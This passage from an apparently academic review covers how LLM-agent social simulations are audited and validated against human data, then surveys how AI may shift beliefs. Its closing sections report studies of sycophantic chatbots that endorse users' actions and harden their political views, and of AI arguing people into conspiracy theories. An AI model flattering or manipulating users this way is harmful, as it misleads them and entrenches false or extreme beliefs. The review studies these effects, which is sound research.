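In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) found that conversation can also change agents' answers on unrelated matters. Eight copies of one model took a personality test before and after discussing a budget for 30 rounds. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same briefing but no discussion. But copies that wrote privately for just as long showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so much of it came from producing text rather than from the other agents. To attribute a change to social influence, researchers therefore need a control group that writes privately as well as one that has no activity between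 tests.

A researcher can find the minimum number of runs by counting the ways to divide the results between two setups. Three runs of the original setup and three of a changed one can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every changed run scores higher than every original run, 2 of the 20 divisions are that extreme, one in each direction, so the p-value is 0.10. Four runs of each lower it to 2 in 70, or 0.03, but only if the results don't overlap. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, and Bin Tareaf used 30 for the baseline and 10 for each change in the repeated games. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

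Even 30 runs may be too few to establish a small effect. In Ye and colleagues' May runs with GPT-5.2, the larger feed raised assortativity by 0.030, but in October it made almost no difference (0.001). More frequent activity had no significant effect in May but raised assortativity by 0.068 in October. Repeating the whole comparison later with new runs is a useful check that few studies include.

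A report should give the full prompts, the exact model version and settings, the number of runs, and the size and uncertainty of each effect. The version is easy to get wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, the runs with conversation used a different DeepSeek model identifier from the runs without it, so a change of model could explain part of the difference. The report should also say how often the code failed to read a reply and how it handled those replies. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the code counted an unreadable reply as a defection, so a model confused by the format would have looked uncooperative. Finally, the report should list the changes to the setup the researchers did not test.

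### An audit of one polarization claim

To help researchers choose what to vary, Ye and colleagues introduced a checklist called TRAILS, which has thirteen categories. Five cover how the setup looks to the model:

- format
- order and placement of instructions
- wording
- presentation of past events
- order of interactions

The other eight cover the simulation itself:

- model
- personas
- beliefs and reasoning
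- memory
- rules of interaction
- interventions
- network or platform
- population

TRAILS has no category for recitation, so researchers have to add those tests themselves.

The accompanying Social Simulation Audit Card turns the checklist into a procedure:

1. State the claim and what it is meant to support.
2. Decide which changes correspond to something in the society or theory under study.
3. Write down the changes, the models, the number of runs and the test the claim must pass, before seeing any results.
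4. Report how much each change affected the result.
5. Limit the claim to what survived.

The claim then gets one of four verdicts. It is robust if it holds under every change tested, and scope-limited if it holds only under some realistic conditions, such as certain networks. It is implementation-sensitive if changing a detail like the persona's format overturns it, and inconclusive if the tests were too few or too imprecise.

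Ye and colleagues' audit shows why the test for a claim has to be set first. They judged the claim that their network formed an echo chamber inconclusive because they had set no threshold for one. If they had required more than half of all interactions to be between agents with the same stance, the claim would have been scope-limited in their May runs, because the share was 46% in the network with the least initial homophily and 54% in the other two. All three networks would have passed a test that required only positive assortativity.

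We can also apply the card to the polarization study by Piao and colleagues, in which 1,000 agents discussed politics for about 40 steps. To test the claim that two camps survive when agents choose their own partners, we could reasonably require that the smaller camp still has at least 30% of the agents at the end of at least 27 out of 30 runs.

| Change | TRAILS category | Realistic condition? | Meaning if the smaller camp falls below 30% |
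|---|---|---|---|
| Random or fixed partners | Rules of interaction | Yes | Choosing partners matters, as claimed |
| More or fewer neutral agents at the start | Population | Yes | The claim holds only for some populations |
| Asking for the agent's stance without asking whether it has "been persuaded" | Wording | No | The question helped to create the camps |
| Listing the stances from right to left | Format | No | The order of the answers helped to create them |
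| Three other model families | Model | Depends on the target | The claim holds only for some AI agents |
| An invented dispute | None | No | The model's knowledge of real politics may have kept the camps apart |

The row on models depends on whether the study is about AI agents or people. A result that holds only for GPT models is a narrower but legitimate finding about AI agents, but it is a serious problem in a study of people, because nothing in human society corresponds to switching from GPT to Claude. Other classifications are also debatable. Ye and colleagues treat how often agents are active as an irrelevant detail of their echo chamber, although people plainly differ in how often they post.

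### Is a full audit worth the cost?

Testing the changes in the table one at a time takes eleven conditions, counting the original, or 330 runs at 30 runs per condition. A run with 1,000 agents and 40 steps needs at least 120,000 model calls, so all 330 need about 40 million. Testing every combination would take 288 conditions and more than a billion calls. One-at-a-time tests are the only realistic choice for a simulation of this size, but they can miss a result that fails only when two details change together.

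Auditing a smaller simulation takes much less computation. Bin Tareaf completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card, using open-weight models and mostly small groups. Researchers could test all the changes with 100 agents and repeat only those that affect the result most with 1,000. However, group size can also change the outcome, as it did in the naming game.

In their May paper, Ye and colleagues argue that scientific claims should be no stronger than the audits that support them. A study that only suggests a possibility has to show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A study that claims to have found a mechanism has to vary the parts of the simulation that could produce the result in another way. A study that recommends a policy needs the most thorough audit. To keep audits affordable, they advise researchers to test the details closest to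 the claimed mechanism, over a meaningful range and on several model families.

One objection is that every scientific method is sensitive to details. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed standard ways to check for this, and that simulations with language models need their own. A second objection is that such simulations should only suggest hypotheses, however robust they are. But researchers already use them to evaluate public health measures and platform rules, and those uses call for the strictest checks.

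The cost of an audit is a better objection, because if only rich laboratories could afford one, only they could make the strongest claims. But a laboratory that can't afford an audit can still publish the same runs with a weaker claim. Showing that a result fails an audit also costs much less than showing that it passes, because one irrelevant change that reverses the result is enough. It therefore makes sense to start with the change most likely to reverse it. Shared collections of ready-made changes would lower the cost further.

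Even a well-funded audit can miss errors that the models share. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so finding a result in four of them is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. All four could be wrong in the same way about how people argue about religion or politics, and changing the prompts would not reveal the error.

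## Comparing the simulation with people

Researchers have to compare the agents with people to find the errors that all the models share. They call this validation, which means testing whether a simulation matches its real target closely enough for its stated purpose. If the study is about AI agents rather than people, they need to compare the simulation with agents in actual use.

### Accurate enough for what?

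A subway map gets distances wrong, yet it works well for planning a trip and badly for estimating a walk. In the same way, a simulation is valid only for a purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, set three minimum requirements:

- **A relevant target.** The researcher tests the mechanism or outcome that the conclusions are about.
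- **Human data.** The evidence comes from people's behavior or from preregistered experiments, not from an impression that the agents seem human.
- **Robustness.** The result holds over several runs and, where feasible, under changes to the main settings.

Studies often compare agents with people on behavior that has little to do with the question the simulation is meant to answer. A researcher simulating how a recommendation algorithm affects social media, for instance, should compare what agents and real users share and whom they follow. Showing that the agents write like real users helps little.

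Larooij and Törnberg also reviewed how researchers had validated their simulations. A database search in March 2025 found 209 papers. They added others from reference lists and kept the 35 in which language-model agents influenced one another and the aim was to simulate human social behavior.

| Kind of validation | Studies using it as a main method | Studies using it as a supplement |
|---|---|---|
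| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgment by people or language models | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with data from people | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Some studies had more than one main method, so the first column adds up to more than 35. Fifteen studies used only subjective assessments, and most reported only one run. One person classified all the studies, so a second reader might have sorted some differently. The field has grown a lot since then. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on March 31, 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

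Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make validation harder than it was for older agent-based models. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Models may portray groups as stereotypes or repeat published findings. They also have no internal check on whether an answer is correct. They become less reliable in situations unlike their training text, which is especially serious for research on belief systems because a new doctrine is such a situation.

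Modelers have traditionally defended a simulation either by showing that it fits data closely or, as Schelling did, by keeping it simple enough for anyone to see why it works. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model simulations currently offer neither advantage.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a simulation resembles people can be ranked from weak to strong.

| Evidence | What the researcher compares | What the comparison can miss |
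|---|---|---|
| It looks plausible | Agents' messages with a reader's idea of how people talk | Fluent agents may change their minds as no person would |
| It matches a known pattern | The group's behavior with a published finding | Another mechanism, or recitation, may produce the same pattern |
| It matches individual answers | Each agent's answers with those of the person it represents | The agent may respond differently to other people |
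| It matches how real groups changed | Agents' changes of stance with people's, from the same start | The researcher may have adjusted the simulation to fit |
| It predicts a change not yet seen | A dated forecast with the later outcome | The forecast may be right for the wrong reasons |

Researchers usually test plausibility by asking people to tell simulated conversations from real ones, as Joon Sung Park and colleagues did in 2022 with an artificial version of Reddit. Passing this test means little, because people are poor at spotting machine-written text. Computer analysis often finds clear differences they miss, such as the simulated messages being longer and more polite. Some studies ask a language model to judge instead, but models tend to favor their own output. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes an even weaker practice, presenting a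 few selected transcripts as evidence of realism while hardly reporting how much the runs varied.

Matching a known pattern is somewhat better evidence. In one study reviewed by Larooij and Törnberg, agents on a simulated Reddit showed the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes influence later reactions, but the effect was stronger in agents than in people. Checking only whether the effect was present would have missed this difference, which matters because a simulation that exaggerates herding would also exaggerate how fast a popular doctrine spreads.

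Even if a simulation reproduces a pattern in human behavior perfectly, the match doesn't explain the pattern. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can be used to multiply numbers even though most people don't multiply that way. They propose a four-level scale that rates the plausibility of a simulation's mechanism separately from its ability to reproduce the pattern.

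Their distinction also applies to the top of the ladder. A barometer helps predict the weather without causing it. Similarly, a simulation might forecast how many people will join a movement but be useless for predicting what happens if the government bans the movement, because the ban could change the conditions that made the forecasts accurate.

### Matching individual answers

In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced these people's answers almost as accurately as the people did when asked again two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because an agent can't be expected to predict answers that the person would not repeat. Larooij and Törnberg left the study out of their review because the agents never interacted. For the same reason, the study can't show whether the agents would respond to an argument as those people would.

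In other comparisons, agents matched individuals much less closely. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini on 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each agent's persona listed one respondent's attributes, including personal values, and the agent answered the same 15 attitude questions as the respondent. The correlation between agents and the people they represented was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5 mini. The paper also cites a set of 19 studies that used much more detailed information about each person and found an average correlation of about 0.2.

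Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure success. Suppose 90 out of 100 people give the same answer. An agent that always gives this answer is right 90% of the time, even though it can't identify the other ten. It would not do well on a correlation, which measures only whether the agent's answers vary with people's answers.

The highest correlation the agents could reach is also well below 1. In the European study, people's profiles explained 19.2% of the variation in their answers, so even an agent that always gave the average answer of people with its profile would reach a correlation of only √0.192, or about 0.44. The two models achieved roughly 60% of that. Better models could come closer to 0.44, but exceeding it would require more information about each person.

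Imitating what people write is another test of individual accuracy. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don’t Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, used posts from politicians and replies from ordinary users on X in the first half of 2023. They asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write the reply a particular user would have written, either from examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on users' replies. They scored the generated replies with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1.

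With examples alone, the imitated replies had a BLEU score of 0.019 in English and 0.005 in German. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 0.239 and 0.021. BLEU gives low scores to replies that express the right opinion in different words, but other measures also showed a large gap between the languages. After fine-tuning, the correlation in sentiment between real and imitated replies was 0.59 in English and 0.25 in German, though the program that scored sentiment may have been less reliable in German.

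Münker and colleagues recommend that researchers validate the parts of a simulation before running it, use it only in the setting where they validated it, and fine-tune the agents instead of relying on prompts. The evidence for fine-tuning comes from one small model and single replies by very active users, so a larger model might need less of it. The evidence for using a simulation only where it was validated is stronger, because the same method gave very different results in two languages.

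### Matching how people change their minds

An agent that states a person's current opinion correctly may still change that opinion when the person wouldn't. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested this with 391 people in the United Kingdom, who stated their positions on three topics, read Reddit comments and stated their positions again. Six language models then simulated each person.

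When the models were given a person's real starting stance, five of the six predicted stances after reading with no systematic bias toward one side. All six failed when they had to generate the starting stance themselves, both on that stance and on the changes that followed. Multi-round simulations of social media rarely use real starting stances.

All six models also chose neutral positions too often, and they changed their stances more often than people did but by smaller amounts. An average can hide this difference. The average change is 0.3 points if one person in ten moves three points and the rest don't move, but it is also 0.3 if six agents in ten each move half a point. Over many rounds, these small, frequent changes could lead the agents to agree where people would not.

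The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. This is a particular problem for simulations of competing doctrines, where the main question is often which arguments persuade people. Agents could change their minds about as much as people do on average and still favor a different doctrine than people would.

### Matching how groups change

*DEBATE* extends the comparison to conversations. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one of 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first privately rated their opinion from 1 to 6. Over three rounds, each person wrote short public posts and chatted for four minutes with each of the other three. They then privately rated their opinion again. Because everyone in a group talked to everyone else, the researchers knew exactly which messages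 each person had seen.

They then built an agent for each person, using the person's demographics, opening opinion, reasons and first post. In the main test, the agents continued the discussion on their own. The table shows the average change in the spread (standard deviation) of opinions within a group. More negative numbers mean stronger convergence. The fine-tuned model was trained on other groups in the same study.

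| | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In public, the agents without fine-tuning converged about twice as much as people did, and in private more than three times as much. The margins on the public figures are wide (±0.17 for people and ±0.14 for Llama), so the private figures are better evidence. Fine-tuning removed most of the excess and also helped two other small models, including on topics not in the training data. In private, the fine-tuned agents converged slightly less than people did.

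The excess probably occurs because agents respond too strongly to their partners. People also moved toward their partners' opinions, but less. One participant started and finished with complete distrust of the major news organizations. The agent in that role announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the fine-tuned agent kept the original view.

The researchers also fitted DeGroot's averaging rule to the data. It made groups converge even more than the agents did, by 0.37 in public, but it did well when the researchers averaged the errors for individual groups. These results are compatible. Suppose the spread falls by 0.5 in one human group and rises by 0.3 in another, for an average fall of 0.1. A simulation that swaps the two changes gets the average right but is off by 0.8 for each group. One that predicts falls of 0.4 and 0.1 gets the average wrong,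 at 0.25, but is off by only 0.1 and 0.4 for the two groups. Reporting only the average change could therefore make the worse simulation look better.

Agents were more accurate when they saw the real messages up to each point instead of one another's. As with the fitted equations, predicting one step well doesn't guarantee an accurate rollout. *DEBATE* covers less than half an hour of discussion among four strangers, so passing it shows that a simulation handles short conversations, but the simulation could still be wrong about a movement that recruits through friendship over several years.

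### Agents against equations on real networks

In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*, a 2026 conference paper, Gu, Luo and colleagues tested agents on much larger groups. They used Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. For each topic, they gave agents the real posts and contacts of about 1,000 very active users. At each of 2,000 steps, one agent read some posts and wrote a new one. With a fixed probability, it also dropped one contact and chose another from five candidates.

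Gu and colleagues compared results from five language models with those from an older model that represents opinions as numbers. The table shows errors in two measures of the final network's structure, modularity (how cleanly the network divides into clusters) and assortativity (the tendency of connected users to share a stance). The last column gives the percentage of correct predictions for users who actually changed their stance. For agents, each cell gives the range over the five language models.

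| Topic | Method | Modularity error | Assortativity error | Changed stances predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Equation | 0.064 | 0.070 | 34% |
| | Agents | 0.026–0.029 | 0.029–0.033 | 34–40% |
| Ukraine | Equation | 0.035 | 0.091 | 41% |
| | Agents | 0.019–0.023 | 0.077–0.084 | 39–46% |
| US election | Equation | 0.026 | 0.002 | 40% |
| | Agents | 0.016–0.024 | 0.006–0.013 | 37–45% |

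The agents reproduced most features of the networks better than the equation did. The exceptions were assortativity and the typical distance between users in the election data, which the equation reproduced better. No language model was best on all three topics.

The agents were much less impressive at predicting changes of stance. Gu and colleagues tested them only on users who changed, because otherwise a rule that always predicted no change would have scored very well. Random guessing among the three possible stances scored 33%, but a rule that moved every user at random to one of the other two stances would score about 50%, more than any of the agents. The test also doesn't count wrong predictions about users who kept their stance, so the scores can't show that the agents can predict who will change. Balanced accuracy, which El and colleagues used, would count those errors without giving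 a high score to a rule that always predicts no change.

The simulation also needed a different setting for each topic. It best reproduced the real network when the probability of replacing a contact was 0.03 for the election, 0.2 for vaccines and 0.5 for Ukraine. A researcher forecasting a new debate wouldn't know which value to use.

The success of these prompted agents need not conflict with the conclusion of Münker and colleagues that prompting is often insufficient, because a simulation can get a network right while getting individual messages wrong. Schelling's model, similarly, produces segregation without a realistic account of how anyone chooses a house. Gu and colleagues' results support using the agents to study how networks divide. They give much less support to the researchers' next step, which was to add invented news to the vaccine simulation. In the simulation, bad news about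 vaccines made average opinion more favorable to vaccines, apparently because the pro-vaccine majority among the agents responded by defending its view. This is an interesting hypothesis about people, but the comparison with real networks didn't test how they react to news.

### Forecasting a change nobody has seen

All these tests used changes that had already happened. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that many apparent predictions in this field are reconstructions of the past. Even without names and dates, a model may recognize an event from its training text.

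For a convincing test, researchers would have to publish the simulation's forecasts before the outcomes occur. The forecasts would also have to beat simple alternatives, such as a prediction of no change or a fitted DeGroot rule, on many topics. If the task is only to predict whether opinion will move up or down, random guessing gets at least eight out of ten topics right about 5% of the time. A single successful forecast is therefore weak evidence, especially if the researchers tried several simulations and reported only the one that worked.

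### The average persona

Many of these failures fit Wu and colleagues' argument that language models tend to play an "average persona", a typical member of a group. A simulation can therefore get a population's average right but have too little variation around it.

They illustrate this with a game in which players choose a number and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 most often chose 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it seldom chose the many other numbers that people also choose. Comparing only the most popular choices would have shown close agreement.

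In the European survey study, people with the same profile gave varied answers, while agents with the same profile hardly differed. Asking the model again produced only 12% of the variation found among such people, so running each persona many times doesn't restore the missing variety. The profile also influenced agents too much. It explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but the variation it produced in Gemini's answers equaled 62% of all the human variation, and in GPT-5 mini's, 47%. Agents thus exaggerate the differences between kinds of people and suppress the differences within each kind. A simulation that started with such agents would have camps that were too uniform and too distinct before the agents interacted.

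Wu and colleagues attribute the average persona to training that rewards common expressions. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted human text perfectly would produce rare opinions as often as people do. Later training on human preferences may also contribute, since other studies have found that it makes a model's output less varied. *Answering the persona, not the person* mentions this possibility but says its results don't establish the cause.

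How much the missing variety matters depends on the question. Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that collective behavior can be very sensitive to it. In a group of 100 people, the first might be willing to join a movement with no other members, the second once it has one member, the third once it has two, and so on up to 99. The first person joins, and each new member brings in the next until everyone has joined. If we replace these people with 100 average personas who each need 50 others to join first, nobody joins, even though the average number needed is almost the same.

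New religions and ideologies usually begin with a few unusual people, so this kind of error could invalidate a simulation of how they spread. Researchers often don't check for it. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies from 2023 to 2025, of which fourteen compared their agents with people or with findings about people. All fourteen checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found that their agents varied too little. Among all 21 studies, there were nine whose questions depended most on variation, and only four of these checked both the average and the variation.

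When simulated answers vary in the wrong way, the relationships between them can also be distorted. In a study by James Bisbee and colleagues, discussed by Wu and colleagues, synthetic respondents' average answers were close to those in a large American election survey. But when the researchers used the synthetic answers to estimate how different factors were related to opinions, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those in the real survey. Results also changed between April and July 2023, so a validation may no longer hold after a company updates its model.

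### Do agents have tidier belief systems than people?

An agent population could match how common each belief is among people and still misrepresent how the beliefs are connected. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured static constraint, Converse's term for how well one attitude predicts another.

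One measure was the share of the total variation in answers that lies along the single scale that best summarizes them. For two equally varied questions whose answers have a positive correlation of r, this share is (1 + r)/2, so it is 60% when the correlation is 0.2 and 80% when it is 0.6. At 80%, a person's position on one scale, such as left to right, largely predicts both answers.

The agents' beliefs showed substantially more constraint than people's. Their answers followed the main scale too closely and lacked weaker patterns found in people's answers. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, constraint fell far more for agents than for people. The agents' beliefs therefore seem to fit together largely because the persona's demographics determine them all, whereas people's beliefs are also connected in other ways.

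These personas contained only demographics, but adding personal values may not solve the problem. The European study included values, and its agents were also too orderly. Its researchers calculated how many independent dimensions the answers to the 15 questions effectively had. The number would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single attitude determined them all. It was 9.7 for people and between 5.0 and 5.3 for the two models.

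Too few such agents would have unusual combinations of beliefs, such as those of devout socialists. People with these combinations can matter a great deal in a conflict between doctrines because they have something in common with both sides, like the agent in the middle that held a bounded-confidence group together. Without them, a simulation may make rival camps look harder to reconcile than they are.

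The excessive convergence found in *DEBATE* has the opposite effect, since it brings opponents together too easily. The two errors could cancel out, producing a realistic final level of polarization even though the simulation's starting beliefs and conversations are both wrong. Comparing only that final level with human data would not reveal the problem, but the simulation would fail as soon as a researcher changed either the beliefs or the conversations, for instance by testing a policy that brings opponents into contact.

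Neither of these survey studies measures dynamic constraint, which is whether changing one belief changes others. Researchers should repeat Coppock and Green's experiments with agents before using agents to study conversion.

### Is exploratory use already justified?

Defenders of these simulations accept many of the criticisms. Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that problems such as bias and lack of diversity are tractable, and that researchers can already use the method for exploratory work. Simulations avoid much of the cost of recruiting people and let researchers try many versions of an experiment before choosing one to run with people.

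There is good evidence for this position. Fine-tuning greatly reduced excessive convergence in *DEBATE*, even on new topics. Agents can also be useful when only group results matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites 57 surveys about personal-care products in which synthetic consumers ranked the products by people's interest in buying them, with about 90% of the reliability people achieve when asked twice. A company choosing which three of ten toothpaste ideas to test doesn't need to know what any particular customer thinks. In exploratory research, a wrong suggestion also does limited harm if an experiment on people follows. Larooij and Törnberg, two of the method's main critics, likewise suggest using it to develop early ideas.

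The critics' main reply is that people may use exploratory results for more than exploration. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that people may treat a generator of plausible text as a guide to policy. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, warns of a serious risk that organizations will use unvalidated simulations for high-stakes decisions. It calls on researchers to stop expanding the field and agree on shared tests, open data and standard methods. Shared tests would also make exploration more useful, since researchers could choose a simulation that had already passed a test on a similar question.

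Critics also doubt that all the problems can be solved. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas can't reproduce behavior specific to a population's circumstances, no matter how detailed the personas are or how large the model is. The proof doesn't apply to agents whose identity changes with the situation, so it is an argument against a common design, not against language models in general. Fine-tuning requires human data from a similar setting, which nobody has for a doctrine that doesn't exist yet. More capable models won't necessarily help either, because a model can also differ from people by reasoning better than they do.

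The defenders seem right about exploratory use as long as the simulation's errors don't determine which ideas look promising. An average persona can help a researcher find confusing survey questions or obvious objections to a message. It is less useful for predicting which fringe belief might attract a following, because the people who would adopt it first are the most likely to be missing from the simulation. A researcher who used agents to choose ten of a hundred doctrines for a study of people could discard the most interesting ones. The study would not reveal this mistake unless it also included some doctrines that the agents rejected, and adding a few would take little extra work.

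## Estimating how AI may shift what people believe

People now discuss their beliefs with AI as well as with one another. ChatGPT alone had reached a billion weekly users by 2026 (Conlon and Schwardmann, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). When people take advice from many neighbors, the neighbors' mistakes partly cancel out, but a slant in one widely used chatbot pushes all its users in the same direction. Unlike a newspaper, the chatbot also answers each person individually. And because companies train new versions partly on what users write, beliefs that a chatbot has influenced can end up in its later training data.

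AI can change beliefs by at least four routes:

- **Persuasion.** Somebody instructs an AI to argue for a position.
- **Flattery.** An AI agrees with people until they hold their existing views more firmly.
- **Convergence.** Many people get similar answers and drift toward the same views.
- **Fake crowds.** Somebody runs coordinated AI accounts that pass for independent people.

Persuasion moves the average opinion, flattery pushes opponents apart, convergence brings them together, and fake crowds distort people's idea of what others think. A single figure for AI's influence would combine effects that partly cancel out, so researchers need to estimate each one separately.

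### Deliberate persuasion

Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and rose more among people who had opposed that candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer people had firm opinions about it. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

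In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Telling models to provide facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, but tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point.

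*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but Hackenburg and colleagues did, and their much larger experiment deserves more weight on this point. It suggests that a source that answers everyone individually gains more persuasive power from the conversation than from knowing whom it is talking to.

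Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for weeks. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. But when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and slowed its replies to human writing speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practiced against it.

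The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A simulation that caps every message at about 60 words, as Nasim and Fay's did, would therefore remove the AI's main advantage over people.

The table shows how long such effects lasted. The last two rows come from the same 2026 study, in which 2,782 people rated their opinions again after 5 to 10 months.

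| Persuader and topic | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| GPT-4o, UK policies | About 10 points | 36% to 42% left after a month |
| Newer AI models, UK policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Human persuaders, UK policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, too small to detect |

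If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The models and issues in these studies differed, but together the results suggest that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. Effects on behavior may fade even more. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

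### Persuasion for and against conspiracy theories

Opinions about candidates and policies are fairly minor parts of most people's belief systems. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of AI persuasion, because believers often base other beliefs on them. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a short, fact-based conversation with a chatbot reduced belief in a person's chosen conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

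AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. Although the average shifts were similar in size, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

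Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered moved in the same direction. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it resembles Converse's dynamic constraint, in which changing one belief changes others.

A language model's training text contains no ready-made case against a new doctrine. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could still lower belief in conspiracy theories within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The samples were 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of these events. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic. When few facts were available, as in the Trump case, the AI relied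 less on evidence and more on reasons to withhold judgment.

The follow-ups gave mixed results. Two months after the Trump conversations, participants were less suspicious about a second attempt on his life. A month after the Kirk conversations, 872 participants answered questions about a church shooting. Those who had talked with the debunking AI were no less suspicious of the official account than the others, but they scored 3.3 points lower on general belief in conspiracies.

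Costello and colleagues also used a persistence analysis developed by Lin and colleagues, which tests whether people whose belief fell most during the first session still believed less at the follow-up. This analysis counts changes from any cause, including changes in the control group, so it doesn't measure the AI's effect. The 1.9 points in the table are an estimate of that effect based on comparing randomly assigned groups, and a forecast should use estimates of this kind.

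### Flattery that hardens existing views

Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a personal conflict and repair it.

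The main evidence on political beliefs comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. A chatbot told to validate people's views made their attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.0 points, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). A chatbot told to disagree made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. One-sided facts caused the increase in extremity, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

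One-sided examples can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a person has to find the rule behind some sets of three numbers. The true rule is "any rising numbers", but the person guesses "even numbers that rise by two". A flattering assistant offers only examples that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. If each example is twice as likely under the guess as under the true rule, three of them raise the person's confidence in the guess from 50% to 89%. The calculation would be correct if the examples were a fair sample, but the assistant chose them to fit the guess, so they contain no new information.

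*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it on people. In one condition, users of an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief if an AI validates each new version of it.

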